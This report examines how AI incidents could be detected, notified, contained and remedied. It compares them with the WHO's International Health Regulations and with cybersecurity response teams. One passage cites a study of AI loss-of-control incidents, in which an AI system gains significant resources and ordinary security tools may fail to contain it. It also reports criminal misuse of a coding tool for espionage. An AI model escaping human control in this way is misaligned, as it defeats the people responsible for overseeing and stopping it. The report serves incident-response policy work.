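# Who should detect, contain and repair AI incidents: developers, national authorities or an international body?

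## What counts as an AI incident, and what are the stages of responding to one?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose to a patient, or criminals use a voice generator to empty someone's bank account. Somebody then has to notice the incident, warn those who can act, stop it, repair the damage and find out how to avoid a repeat. Most countries settled long ago who does these jobs after a train crash or a factory fire, but who should do them after an AI incident is still unsettled.

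These questions are harder to settle because AI incidents can cross borders. A company may train a model in one country and run it on computers in a second, and the model may cause harm in a third, but each authority's powers stop at its own border. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a non-profit's account of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, reports that most participants wanted common definitions and cross-border arrangements for this reason. Others doubted that governments with different appetites for risk, capacities and geopolitical positions would ever agree on them.

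In one case, a state-sponsored group with links to China used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American company Anthropic, to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic noticed the campaign and disrupted it. The victims' governments had the legal duty to protect that infrastructure, but the company could see what was happening and had the means to cut the attackers off.

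### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has drafted definitions that it hopes different legal systems can share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, start from a single distinction, between harm that has happened and harm that might. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

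- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is therefore a hazard and not an incident. The definition of an incident is otherwise broad, covering deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, and including harm done while a company is still building a system.

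Perset and Aranda place two categories above the ordinary incident. A serious incident involves a death or harm of similar gravity. An AI disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources, so a failure that a large state could manage might be a disaster for a small island state.

The Future Society published a different scale in 2025, based on speed and spread. According to the summary in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), an incident is limited in scope, contained and recoverable. An emergency moves faster and needs immediate national or even international intervention. A crisis, the most severe stage, is a disruption that causes large-scale harm and often crosses borders or sectors. On this scale "incident" means only the mildest stage, whereas the OECD uses it for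 the whole range of actual harm. The OECD's wider sense is more useful for deciding who should respond, because nobody knows at the start how far an event will escalate. "Emergency" and "crisis" can keep The Future Society's meanings.

A case from 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of the definition. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They could read about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, the digital keys that software uses to prove its identity to other software. A criminal could have done a great deal of damage with those keys. Gomez and colleagues classify the event as a strong near miss.

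Even when the facts are agreed, whether the Moltbook exposure counts as an incident depends on the definition used. The AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors accept alleged harms and near-harms, has an entry for it. The European Union's AI Act has a much narrower category, the "serious incident", which requires death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The exposure most likely falls outside that category and the legal duty attached to it, unless a regulator decides that leaving people's data open was itself a breach of their rights. The OECD's scheme classes it as a hazard, which is separate from an incident, though the same doubt about rights applies.

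Definitions also differ over how directly the AI system must contribute to the harm. The AI Incident Database lists an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues excluded the same case under their own criteria because, in their view, the chatbot could have helped detect the attacker but had no part in causing the attack.

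A third disagreement concerns harm that builds up without any single event. OpenAI has disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and there are reports of hospitalisations and deaths among users of several companies' chatbots. The OECD's phrase "series of events" could cover this pattern. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers "critical safety incidents", which The Future Society reads as single episodes. On that reading, the law would not cover harm that accumulates gradually across many users.

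Gomez and colleagues warn that if the definition of an AI incident is too narrow, authorities never hear of events in which AI played a real but indirect part. A definition that is too broad swamps responders with reports that call for no joint action. The Future Society recommends a broad definition with duties that rise with severity, so that companies must report grave incidents and may report near misses. That seems right, because a government can collect reports of many more events than it can mobilise for. But this approach depends on rating severity well, and Gomez and colleagues found that existing scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm.

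### The stages of a response

Responding to an incident breaks down into five stages.

1. Detection means noticing that an incident is happening and recognising what it is. The second half is often the harder one. A hospital may see the poisoned patients and have no idea that a chatbot lies behind them.
2. Notification means formally telling a designated authority.
3. Containment means stopping the incident from continuing or spreading.
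4. Remediation means removing the cause, restoring what was damaged and compensating those harmed.
5. Learning means investigating what went wrong and passing the lesson to others who could make the same mistake.

The order of the stages is more logical than chronological. A developer may well switch off a faulty system before filing the report. The list leaves out escalation, which means passing an incident from national to international handling, because it can happen at any point after detection and some incidents never need it.

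Work on the stages of incident response has been uneven. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that reports make sense across countries, but they state that they offer no guidance on preventive or corrective action. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by the American research organisation RAND of cases in which people can no longer control an AI system, also finds gaps at the later stages: companies have no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response, and ordinary cybersecurity tools may fail to contain a system that has already gained control of significant resources. A reporting scheme without the means to act on reports has limited value. The Future Society says such rules "document incidents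 faster without preventing them".

China has gone further than most countries in writing down the stages of response. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls it the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at national level. The stages come from a general disaster statute, the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), which had separate chapters on prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling and rescue, and reconstruction. The legislature revised the law in June 2024, effective 1 November, keeping the four phases and adding a chapter on management and command. China Daily (2024) reported that the revision was meant to clarify the responsibilities of all parties.

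*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI was added to China's emergency-response system in two steps. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security among the areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The severity level depends partly on how important the affected service and data are and how much business is lost, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

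Accounts of the guide differ on its last phase. Zhang and colleagues call it recovery and reconstruction, as in the law. Two summaries of the guide, Digital Policy Alert's *National cybersecurity standardisation technical committee adopted guide on generated artificial intelligence service* and a notice from the legal publisher LexisNexis, call it review and improvement. The summaries are probably closer to the text, since Zhang and colleagues themselves report that companies must assess their own responses after an emergency. The table follows the summaries and shows roughly how the two Chinese versions match the five stages.

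| Stage | Emergency Response Law | TC260 guide for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | Prevention and preparedness | Preparedness |
| Detection | Monitoring and early warning | Monitoring and early warning |
| Notification | No phase of its own | No phase of its own |
| Containment | Response and rescue | Response |
| Remediation | Recovery and reconstruction | No phase of its own |
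| Learning | No phase of its own | Review and improvement |

The Chinese sequence starts earlier, before anything has gone wrong, and Zhang and colleagues think most of the effort belongs there. They compare this early work to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes, and note that China's current rules aim mainly at harmful content and security breaches and still cover catastrophic risk only thinly. The guide's last phase is narrower than the law's, which includes rebuilding, such as replacing houses after a flood. The guide's is about learning, and none of its phases is named for repair or compensation. Neither version has a phase for notification, perhaps because a scheme written for one state can treat telling the authorities as part of monitoring. Notification between states needs separate treatment because they have no common authority to tell.

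### Who takes part

The companies closest to an incident are the developer and the deployer. The developer trains the model and usually controls access to it. The deployer uses another company's model in its own product or work, as a bank does when it builds a customer helpline on a chatbot it has bought. The Future Society points out that developers understand how the model behaves while deployers see how it affects people, and that confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically keep each from seeing the other's data. A cloud provider is often involved too. It rents out the computers the model runs on and can cut off access to them.

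On the public side, a regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes and impose penalties within its territory. An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually without any power to enforce rules. Governments designed the institutes this way because developers give them early access to models voluntarily and might stop if the institutes could also punish them. According to The Future Society, this leaves the best technical knowledge with bodies that cannot compel anyone, and regulators often lack it. Computer security incident response teams, or CSIRTs, help organisations contain and repair cyber incidents, and many already work with counterparts abroad. International organisations, such as the World Health Organization in public health, collect alerts from their member states and help them act together, but have only the powers those states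 have given them.

### Four questions for every stage

Asking the same four questions about each stage helps to decide which of these actors should do what. The later sections use these questions throughout, although no law or international framework prescribes them.

1. Who can see the incident?
2. Who has the means to act?
3. Who has lawful authority to act, or to make others act?
4. Does the harm, or the remedy, cross borders?

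Suppose a company in one country runs a chatbot from data centres in another, and pharmacies in forty countries use it to answer customers' questions. After an update, the chatbot in some languages recommends ten times the correct dose of a children's medicine. The fault is a near miss until someone follows the advice, an incident when the first child falls ill, and an emergency if cases mount across several countries faster than anyone can warn the pharmacies.

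Detection goes badly at first because each party has only part of the evidence. The developer can see the conversations, but the answers look fluent and nothing in them shows that a child has been hurt. A poison centre in one country sees three overdoses in a day but doesn't know about any update. A dozen other countries have one case each, too few to attract attention. Someone would have to combine the national reports to see the pattern, and no one has that job.

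The poison centre notifies its country's medicines regulator. That regulator has clear authority over the country's pharmacies, but it may have no contact at the developer and no duty to warn the other thirty-nine countries.

At the containment stage, by contrast, the developer can restore the previous version everywhere within the hour, without anyone's permission. The regulator can order its own pharmacies to switch the chatbot off, but that protects only one of the forty countries. The cloud provider could shut down the whole service, but that would also cut off every harmless use. The regulator in the developer's home country is best placed to give the company an order, but it may have no patients to protect and no law that covers harm abroad. These limits matter little if the developer acts promptly. If it disputes the evidence or responds slowly, most of the authorities with a reason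 to intervene cannot compel it to restore the previous version.

Responsibility for remediation is also divided. Only the developer can correct the fault, while hospitals in each country treat the children. A family seeking compensation may have to sue a company in another country. In the learning stage, the developer holds the records that explain the error, and rival companies about to release similar updates are among those with the most to gain from them.

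The developer could not contain the incident by itself if it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the pharmacies were running their own copies. It could still announce the fault and offer a corrected version, but it could no longer withdraw the faulty one. Someone would have to find every organisation with a copy, in forty countries, and persuade or order each one to replace it.

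## How do the International Health Regulations divide the work between countries and the WHO?

Governments face a similar problem with a virus, because no one can recall it and officials in many countries have to find the cases one by one. Governments have had shared rules for this work for more than a century. The current rules, the International Health Regulations, are a binding agreement from 2005 that covers 196 states. Countries detect outbreaks, contain them and treat the sick. The World Health Organization (WHO) verifies reports, warns other countries, declares international emergencies and gives non-binding advice.

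### From a sick passenger to the WHO

On 1 April 2026 the Dutch-flagged cruise ship M/V Hondius left Ushuaia, Argentina, carrying 147 people from 23 countries. It visited Antarctica and several remote Atlantic islands before mooring off Cabo Verde, according to Daily FT's *WHO monitors Hantavirus outbreak, says global risk remains low* (2026). By 2 May two people had died of a severe respiratory illness and a third was critically ill. The United Kingdom notified the WHO that day. The same day, a laboratory in South Africa found hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, in a patient in intensive care, according to the WHO's first bulletin on the outbreak (2026).

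The rules that led to this notification start at the local level. Their current text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Annex 1 requires every state to build the capacity to detect disease or death above the level expected for the time and place. Local health workers must report what they find immediately. Ship captains must tell the port of destination about signs of infectious disease on board as early as possible before arrival.

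National officials should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours of receiving it. This limit appears in Annex 1, among the capacities a state has to develop. A WHO (2023) compilation records proposals from Russia, Malaysia, India, New Zealand and the United States to add the limit to Article 6, which governs notification, but the final text of that article does not include it.

To make the assessment, officials work through four questions in Annex 2:

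1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. The outbreak on the Hondius would easily have met this threshold, because it had killed two people, a cluster of this kind is unusual on a cruise ship, and the passengers were due to go home to 23 countries. Officials didn't need to know the cause first, and the current Annex 2 specifically requires them to apply the test to clusters of severe acute respiratory disease whose cause is unknown. Researchers have since used this two-out-of-four test as a model for deciding when an AI incident needs international handling.

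A state must always notify the WHO of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For a longer list of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, the state must always use the four questions to determine whether it has to notify the WHO.

After the assessment, the state has 24 hours to notify the WHO through its national focal point, the office that sends and receives official alerts at any hour. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken. The time limits for assessment and notification add up to three days, but that period begins only when a report reaches national officials. An outbreak can spread for weeks before that if local clinics don't recognise it.

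Article 6 covers only events within a state's own territory, so it fits poorly when a Dutch ship is in the Atlantic and its patient is in a South African hospital. Article 9 helps to close this gap by requiring a state that receives evidence of a health risk abroad, for example through an infected traveller, to inform the WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Germany passed on such information in July 2026 about an American humanitarian worker with Ebola whom doctors had evacuated from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

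### What a focal point does

The British focal point is a team in the UK Health Security Agency, the public body responsible for protecting against infectious disease. The UK Government publishes the team's working rules in *International Health Regulations 2005*, a communications protocol updated in September 2025. The team can be reached by phone and email at any hour. Anyone with an urgent matter should phone first, then send the details in writing.

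It acts for the whole of the UK, the Crown Dependencies and the Overseas Territories, and no other British body should contact the WHO directly under the Regulations. It therefore covers Tristan da Cunha, an island of a few hundred people where the Hondius had called and where a laboratory later confirmed one of the cases (WHO, 2026).

When a hospital or local health agency raises a concern, the team makes a first judgement with specialists in the disease and, outside England, with the territory's health authority. If the event is notifiable, the team has 24 hours from the assessment to write a formal notification, explain its reasoning and get approval from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department must also approve any informal communication with the WHO about an event below the threshold for notification.

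Much of the communication goes from the WHO to countries. The WHO posts less urgent news about outbreaks on a secure website for focal points, and telephones or e-mails them with urgent news. The British team decides who in the country needs to know. If the WHO asks about a suspected incident in the UK, the team must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

### What the WHO can do without a government's consent

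Under Article 9, the WHO can consider reports from other sources, such as the press, doctors or another government, without waiting for an official notification. It must then ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply and whatever information it has. The WHO offers to help assess the risk. If the country refuses the offer and the danger is great enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the country's views into account.

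A government can't veto an emergency declaration either. The Regulations define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. When the WHO's Director-General believes one is under way, he consults the affected country. If they can't agree within 48 hours, he asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for advice. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state may argue its case before the committee but can't ask for a postponement. The Director-General makes the final decision after hearing the committee's advice.

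Declaring an international health emergency allows the WHO's Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless he extends them. They can cover almost anything a health ministry might do, from contact tracing to refusing entry to travellers, but only governments can put them into effect.

The Hondius illustrates the early steps better than the later ones, because the WHO rated the global risk as low and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the WHO has declared an international emergency, shows the later steps more clearly. In August the Director-General issued separate recommendations for groups of states according to the risk they faced (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The committee met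 for a third time on 17 November, and he updated his recommendations eight days later. According to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), he called for intensified action where the disease was spreading in the Congo and asked other countries only for targeted checks on travellers who might have been exposed.

The table shows who does what at each stage.

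| Stage | Countries | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Run surveillance and assess urgent reports within 48 hours | Looks for other reports and asks governments to verify them |
| Notification | Notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment | Passes on what other states need to know |
| Escalation | Give their views to the Director-General and the committee | Declares the emergency |
| Containment | Trace contacts, impose quarantine and control borders | Recommends measures and sends experts if the country accepts |
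| Remediation | Treat the sick | Helps states obtain medicines, vaccines and equipment |
| Learning | Report on how they have carried out the Regulations | Shares lessons and reviews how the rules work |

### How the system has performed

The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. The WHO announced the outbreak that month but declared an emergency only on 8 August, when nearly a thousand people had died. More than 11,000 had died by the time the epidemic ended. Weak local surveillance accounts for the delay in identifying the virus, but the WHO was largely responsible for the delay in declaring an emergency, since it had known about the outbreak for more than four months.

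The WHO's power to use unofficial sources proved useful with COVID-19. Its staff learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the health commission in Wuhan, not from a notification by China's focal point. They asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, although the Regulations allow only 24 hours for a first reply. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to advise declaring an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January. He advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but many governments imposed them.

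South Africa's experience in November 2021 is the one most likely to discourage other countries from reporting. Its scientists found a new variant of the coronavirus, and the government reported it to the WHO on 24 November. Two days later the WHO named it Omicron. By then the UK had suspended flights from southern Africa, and the European Union and the United States soon announced restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

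The Regulations do limit such measures. A state that goes beyond the WHO's advice must have scientific grounds, and it must not restrict traffic more than it needs to for the protection it wants. If the measure seriously disrupts travel or trade, the state has 48 hours to inform the WHO and give its reasons. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider but has no means of making it comply.

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 shows how little a declaration can achieve by itself. Uganda and the neighbouring Congo faced the same virus under the same rules. Uganda controlled its outbreak quickly, and the Emergency Committee praised it for doing so, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The Congo passed 5,000 confirmed cases in August and had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November.

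Some of this difference has nothing to do with the Regulations. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola, and insecurity in the Congo kept responders away from patients. The Congolese health minister also said that infected people stayed in their communities for longer because the early symptoms are less distinctive than those of other types. But the WHO's Director-General thought late detection had played a part too, saying in August that the epidemic "had a big head start", as quoted in Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026).

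### Why governments report late

By 2012 only one party to the Regulations still lacked a focal point, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) analysed the drills that the WHO has run for focal points in the Western Pacific almost every year since 2008, and found that on average 99% of the offices could be reached by e-mail. The drills can't test whether an office would have permission to speak in a real outbreak.

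The best evidence on that point comes from *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021), which invited all 196 focal points to answer 56 questions in October and November 2019, just before the pandemic. Almost all of the 121 that replied knew how to contact the WHO, but more than 35% said officials in other ministries and agencies had to clear their notifications. Only 55% believed most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to involve them. More than 10% had no system for answering urgent messages at all hours, which is the basic purpose of a focal point.

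The survey also asked what affected prompt notification. The figures below are the shares of respondents who pointed to each factor.

| Factor | Share |
|---|---|
| Concern about how the WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's image | 40% |
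| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |

In the same survey, 69% of respondents said they usually sent a notification 24 to 48 hours after deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% said 48 to 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours, so late reporting appears to have been normal. The true picture may be worse, because the WHO commissioned the study, focal points were judging their own performance, and 75 countries didn't answer. Only 5% said they had ever decided against notifying a potential emergency, and one of them gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact".

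The Regulations partly address these fears by generally requiring the WHO to keep a notification confidential from other states while it assesses the event. But this protection ends once the WHO declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that the country lacks the capacity to stop the disease. A government worried about tourism therefore has the least protection in the cases that would hurt it most.

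Unofficial reports put pressure on governments to disclose outbreaks, because a government gains less by keeping quiet if doctors, journalists or a neighbouring country are likely to reveal the outbreak anyway. This pressure is probably stronger than any legal pressure, because the Regulations contain no penalty for late reporting. States are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation, and arbitration is compulsory only for those that have agreed to it in advance. The Regulations also provide no compensation for a country that reports promptly and loses trade as a result.

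### The 2024 amendments and the states outside them

The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states meet, amended the Regulations in June 2024 to try to fix some of these weaknesses. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They require each state to have a National IHR Authority, which coordinates work on the Regulations across its government. This could help focal points whose colleagues in other ministries don't know what they do, although a country may give both jobs to the same body. The UK put its authority in the Health Security Agency, which already housed its focal point.

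The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely across several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
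- it requires rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society

The new term fills a gap in the Regulations, which gave the word "pandemic" no legal meaning when the WHO began using it for COVID-19 in March 2020. The practical effect is modest, because the Director-General's recommendations remain advice at both levels and the duties to cooperate are the same. In January 2020, some members of the Emergency Committee had wanted an intermediate alert for events that were worrying but not yet an emergency, but the amendments added a level at the top instead.

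Other changes are matters of emphasis. If a country refuses the WHO's help, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", share information about that country when the danger justifies it. A new committee of states will oversee implementation, but the text describes it as "non-punitive". A new financing mechanism is meant to help poorer countries build up their surveillance and response.

Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments, according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision, and earlier versions of the Regulations still apply to them. The most important of the eleven is the United States, which had first proposed revising the Regulations together with forty other WHO members and endorsed the result, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) describes. A new administration rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying it was protecting national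 sovereignty. The WHO's Director-General replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies", Health Policy Watch reported. The text supports him on the main point, since it recognises each state's right to make its own health laws and gives the WHO no power to override them.

Two countries have gone further and moved to leave the WHO. The United States began a twelve-month withdrawal in January 2025. Argentina followed, and the Assembly formally took note of its exit in 2026 in the hope that relations would resume, according to *Ninguna otra medida* (Czubaj, 2026). The Hondius had sailed from an Argentine port only weeks earlier, so investigators tracing the infection might well have needed information from a country that was leaving the organisation. A country outside the WHO can still take part in the Regulations if it formally accepts them, but it is not obliged to.

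### How far the comparison with AI holds

The health system's greatest strength is its ability to combine weak signals from many places. In the pharmacy chatbot example, poison centres could report to national offices, and those offices to a common coordinator, who could connect the cases. The coordinator wouldn't need to know at first that a chatbot was responsible, just as the UK could report the illness on the Hondius as an unexplained respiratory disease. Several proposals for AI would create national focal points for this purpose.

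Finding the cause of an AI incident would be harder than finding the cause of a disease outbreak. Evidence about an outbreak comes mostly from clinics and laboratories that governments run or regulate, so states with a duty to report can get the data they need. In AI, a few companies hold the conversation logs, the records of who is using a model and the results of internal tests. A focal point could pass on only what those companies had told it. An international duty to report would therefore achieve little without national laws that make developers report to their governments first. The closest parallel in the Regulations is the ship's captain, a private person who must report illness on board before reaching port.

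Which countries take part also matters much more for AI than for disease. A dangerous virus can emerge almost anywhere, so the WHO needs a focal point in every state, whereas the leading AI developers are concentrated in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China. If a small state didn't join an AI network, the network would lose some reports of harm. If the United States stayed out, as it has with the 2024 amendments, the network would lose its official channel to the government with the most authority over companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

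The comparison with AI is weakest for containment. Each government has to control a virus in its own territory, and the WHO has to address its advice to all of them. A developer that hosts its own model, like the one behind the pharmacy chatbot, could withdraw a faulty version everywhere before an emergency committee had met. An international body would add little in that case unless the company refused to act or did not realise anything was wrong.

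The deadlines don't suit AI incidents either. Three days may be tolerable for a disease that takes days or weeks to pass from one person to the next, but software can cause damage much faster. The researchers who got into Moltbook's database needed less than three minutes.

Some AI incidents are also deliberate attacks, which raises two problems that are rare in public health. A detailed warning about a weakness in a model may help other attackers exploit it, so the WHO's practice of telling all states what they need to know could lead to more attacks. The government with the duty to report may also be behind the incident itself. For example, no one could have expected China's focal point to report the espionage that a group with links to the Chinese state carried out using Claude Code.

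Commercial pressure, however, works in much the same way in public health and AI. A developer that reports a dangerous fault may see countries block its product while rivals with the same fault keep quiet. Something similar happened to South Africa, which faced travel bans after reporting the Omicron variant. The developer's home government may also want to protect it, for the same reasons that health ministries protect tourism. An AI scheme would need to reduce this pressure, such as by keeping early reports confidential, and the health system's measures have not been enough.

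An AI incident resembles an outbreak much more closely once copies of a model's weights are circulating, because the developer can no longer withdraw them. The health system's division of work then makes sense for AI too, with national authorities containing the incident and an international body warning everyone else. Weights are in some ways easier to deal with than a virus, because they don't normally spread unless people copy them, large models need expensive hardware, and a test on one unmodified copy holds for all the others. But an epidemic often fades as people become immune or change their behaviour, while a copy of a model on someone's hard drive will work just as well years later.

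## How do national and international cybersecurity response teams work together?

Cybersecurity teams have decades of experience with faults in software that thousands of organisations run on their own machines. They have no equivalent of the WHO, and nobody can declare an international cyber emergency or give orders to every country's responders. Hundreds of teams in governments, companies and universities help one another, mainly because each expects to need help later.

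### From one worm to a worldwide forum

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It soon slowed or stopped several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of all those connected. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analysed the worm and wrote fixes, but they had trouble sharing them because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried their email. A friend of Morris's anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but they reached most people too late to be useful.

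Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency was funding a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The university later registered "CERT" as a trademark, which is one reason many teams call themselves computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) instead.

Other organisations soon had their own teams. In October 1989 a second worm spread through a network that linked NASA with laboratories in several countries, and the teams struggled to coordinate across time zones and institutions. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, known as FIRST, which now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. To join, a new team needs existing members to vouch for it. FIRST keeps a directory, trains people and maintains several technical standards, but it does not direct anyone's response to an attack.

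### What a national team does

A national CSIRT collects reports of attacks, warns organisations that may be next and helps victims recover. Most are neither police forces nor regulators, so they can advise a hospital to disconnect a server but usually can't force it to. The American agency CISA has more power than most because it can order civilian federal agencies to install a fix, but private companies are generally free to ignore its advice.

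Suppose attackers steal patient records from a hospital in Kenya and copy them to a rented server in Poland. A request for help would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital tells Kenya's national team and hands over the server's address and the times of the connections.
2. The Kenyan team looks up its Polish counterpart in a directory and sends the evidence.
3. The Polish team contacts the company that rents out the server, which can take it offline and preserve what is on it.
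4. The Polish team reports back, and warns other countries if the server also holds records from their hospitals.

This can take a few hours, whereas a formal request for evidence between two countries' courts often takes months. The speed depends on goodwill, because the Polish team generally has no duty to answer by a deadline and the company may refuse to act without a court order. But teams send each other such requests all the time, so a team that ignored them would soon have trouble getting help itself.

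Responders rely on personal contacts more than on the directory, because a message from a stranger about a secret flaw could be a trick. They prefer to deal with people they have met at conferences or worked with before, and they exchange encryption keys in advance.

### Shared tools

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that tell the recipient of a message who else may see it. British officials devised it in the early 2000s, and FIRST maintains the current version.

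| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The wider cybersecurity community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels let teams warn one another without tipping off attackers. A national team can send power companies the full details of a weakness under an amber label and publish only a general warning. The labels have no legal force, so a team that ignores one mainly risks losing access to later messages.

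Responders also need a common way to identify each flaw. Since 1999 the American non-profit MITRE has run a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw its own number. Several hundred companies and agencies around the world can now issue these numbers. FIRST maintains a separate system that rates severity from 0 to 10. The catalogue serves responders worldwide but depends on US government funding, which came within a day of running out in April 2025 before CISA extended the contract.

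Coordinated disclosure is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The person who finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, and a CSIRT may act as go-between if the two don't know or trust each other. They agree on a date to publish the flaw, often about 90 days away. The maker writes a fix and may send it early to companies that distribute the software, so that users everywhere can install it at once. While the flaw is secret, users are exposed without knowing it, and an attacker may find it too. The deadline limits this risk and stops the maker from putting off the repair indefinitely.

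### The European Union's layers

The European Union has gone further than anyone else in turning this cooperation into law. Its NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires every member state to have at least one CSIRT. It also covers most medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, banking and health. After a significant incident, such an organisation must report to its national CSIRT or regulator in three steps:

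1. Within 24 hours of learning of the incident, it sends an early warning that says whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries could be affected.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact.
3. Within one month of that notification, it sends a final report on the likely cause and the measures it has taken.

In return, the CSIRT should reply to the organisation within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and give advice if asked. If the incident affects other member states, the authorities must inform them without undue delay.

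NIS2 places the duty to report directly on the company or hospital that has the evidence, whereas the International Health Regulations bind only states. But NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. In May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 member states for not having passed all the required laws.

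Above the national teams are two networks and an agency.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| National CSIRTs | At least one team in each member state | Help victims and handle reports |
| CSIRTs Network | The national teams and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions | Shares technical information and coordinates work on cross-border incidents |
| EU-CyCLONe | Officials who manage cyber crises in each member state | Assesses the wider consequences of a large incident and advises political leaders |
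| ENISA | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Provides both networks with a secretariat and organises exercises |

The two networks deal with different decisions. Technical staff can work out how malicious software spreads, but they can't decide whether to close an airport or which hospitals should get help first. EU-CyCLONe, short for the European Cyber Crisis Liaison Organisation Network, gives the officials who advise on such choices a shared understanding of what is happening. Neither network can order a member state to act.

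The EU has also begun to pay for responders in advance through its Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private companies under contract to help when a large incident overwhelms a country's own teams. In June 2026 the EU gave Ukraine access to the reserve, according to CERT-EU.

### A directory at the United Nations

The United Nations launched a worldwide directory of cyber contacts in May 2024. Joining is voluntary, and more than a hundred states have done so. Each can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. The directory mainly serves governments that have no other reliable way to reach each other. For example, a state that traces an attack to a rival's territory could use it to ask for an explanation before making a public accusation.

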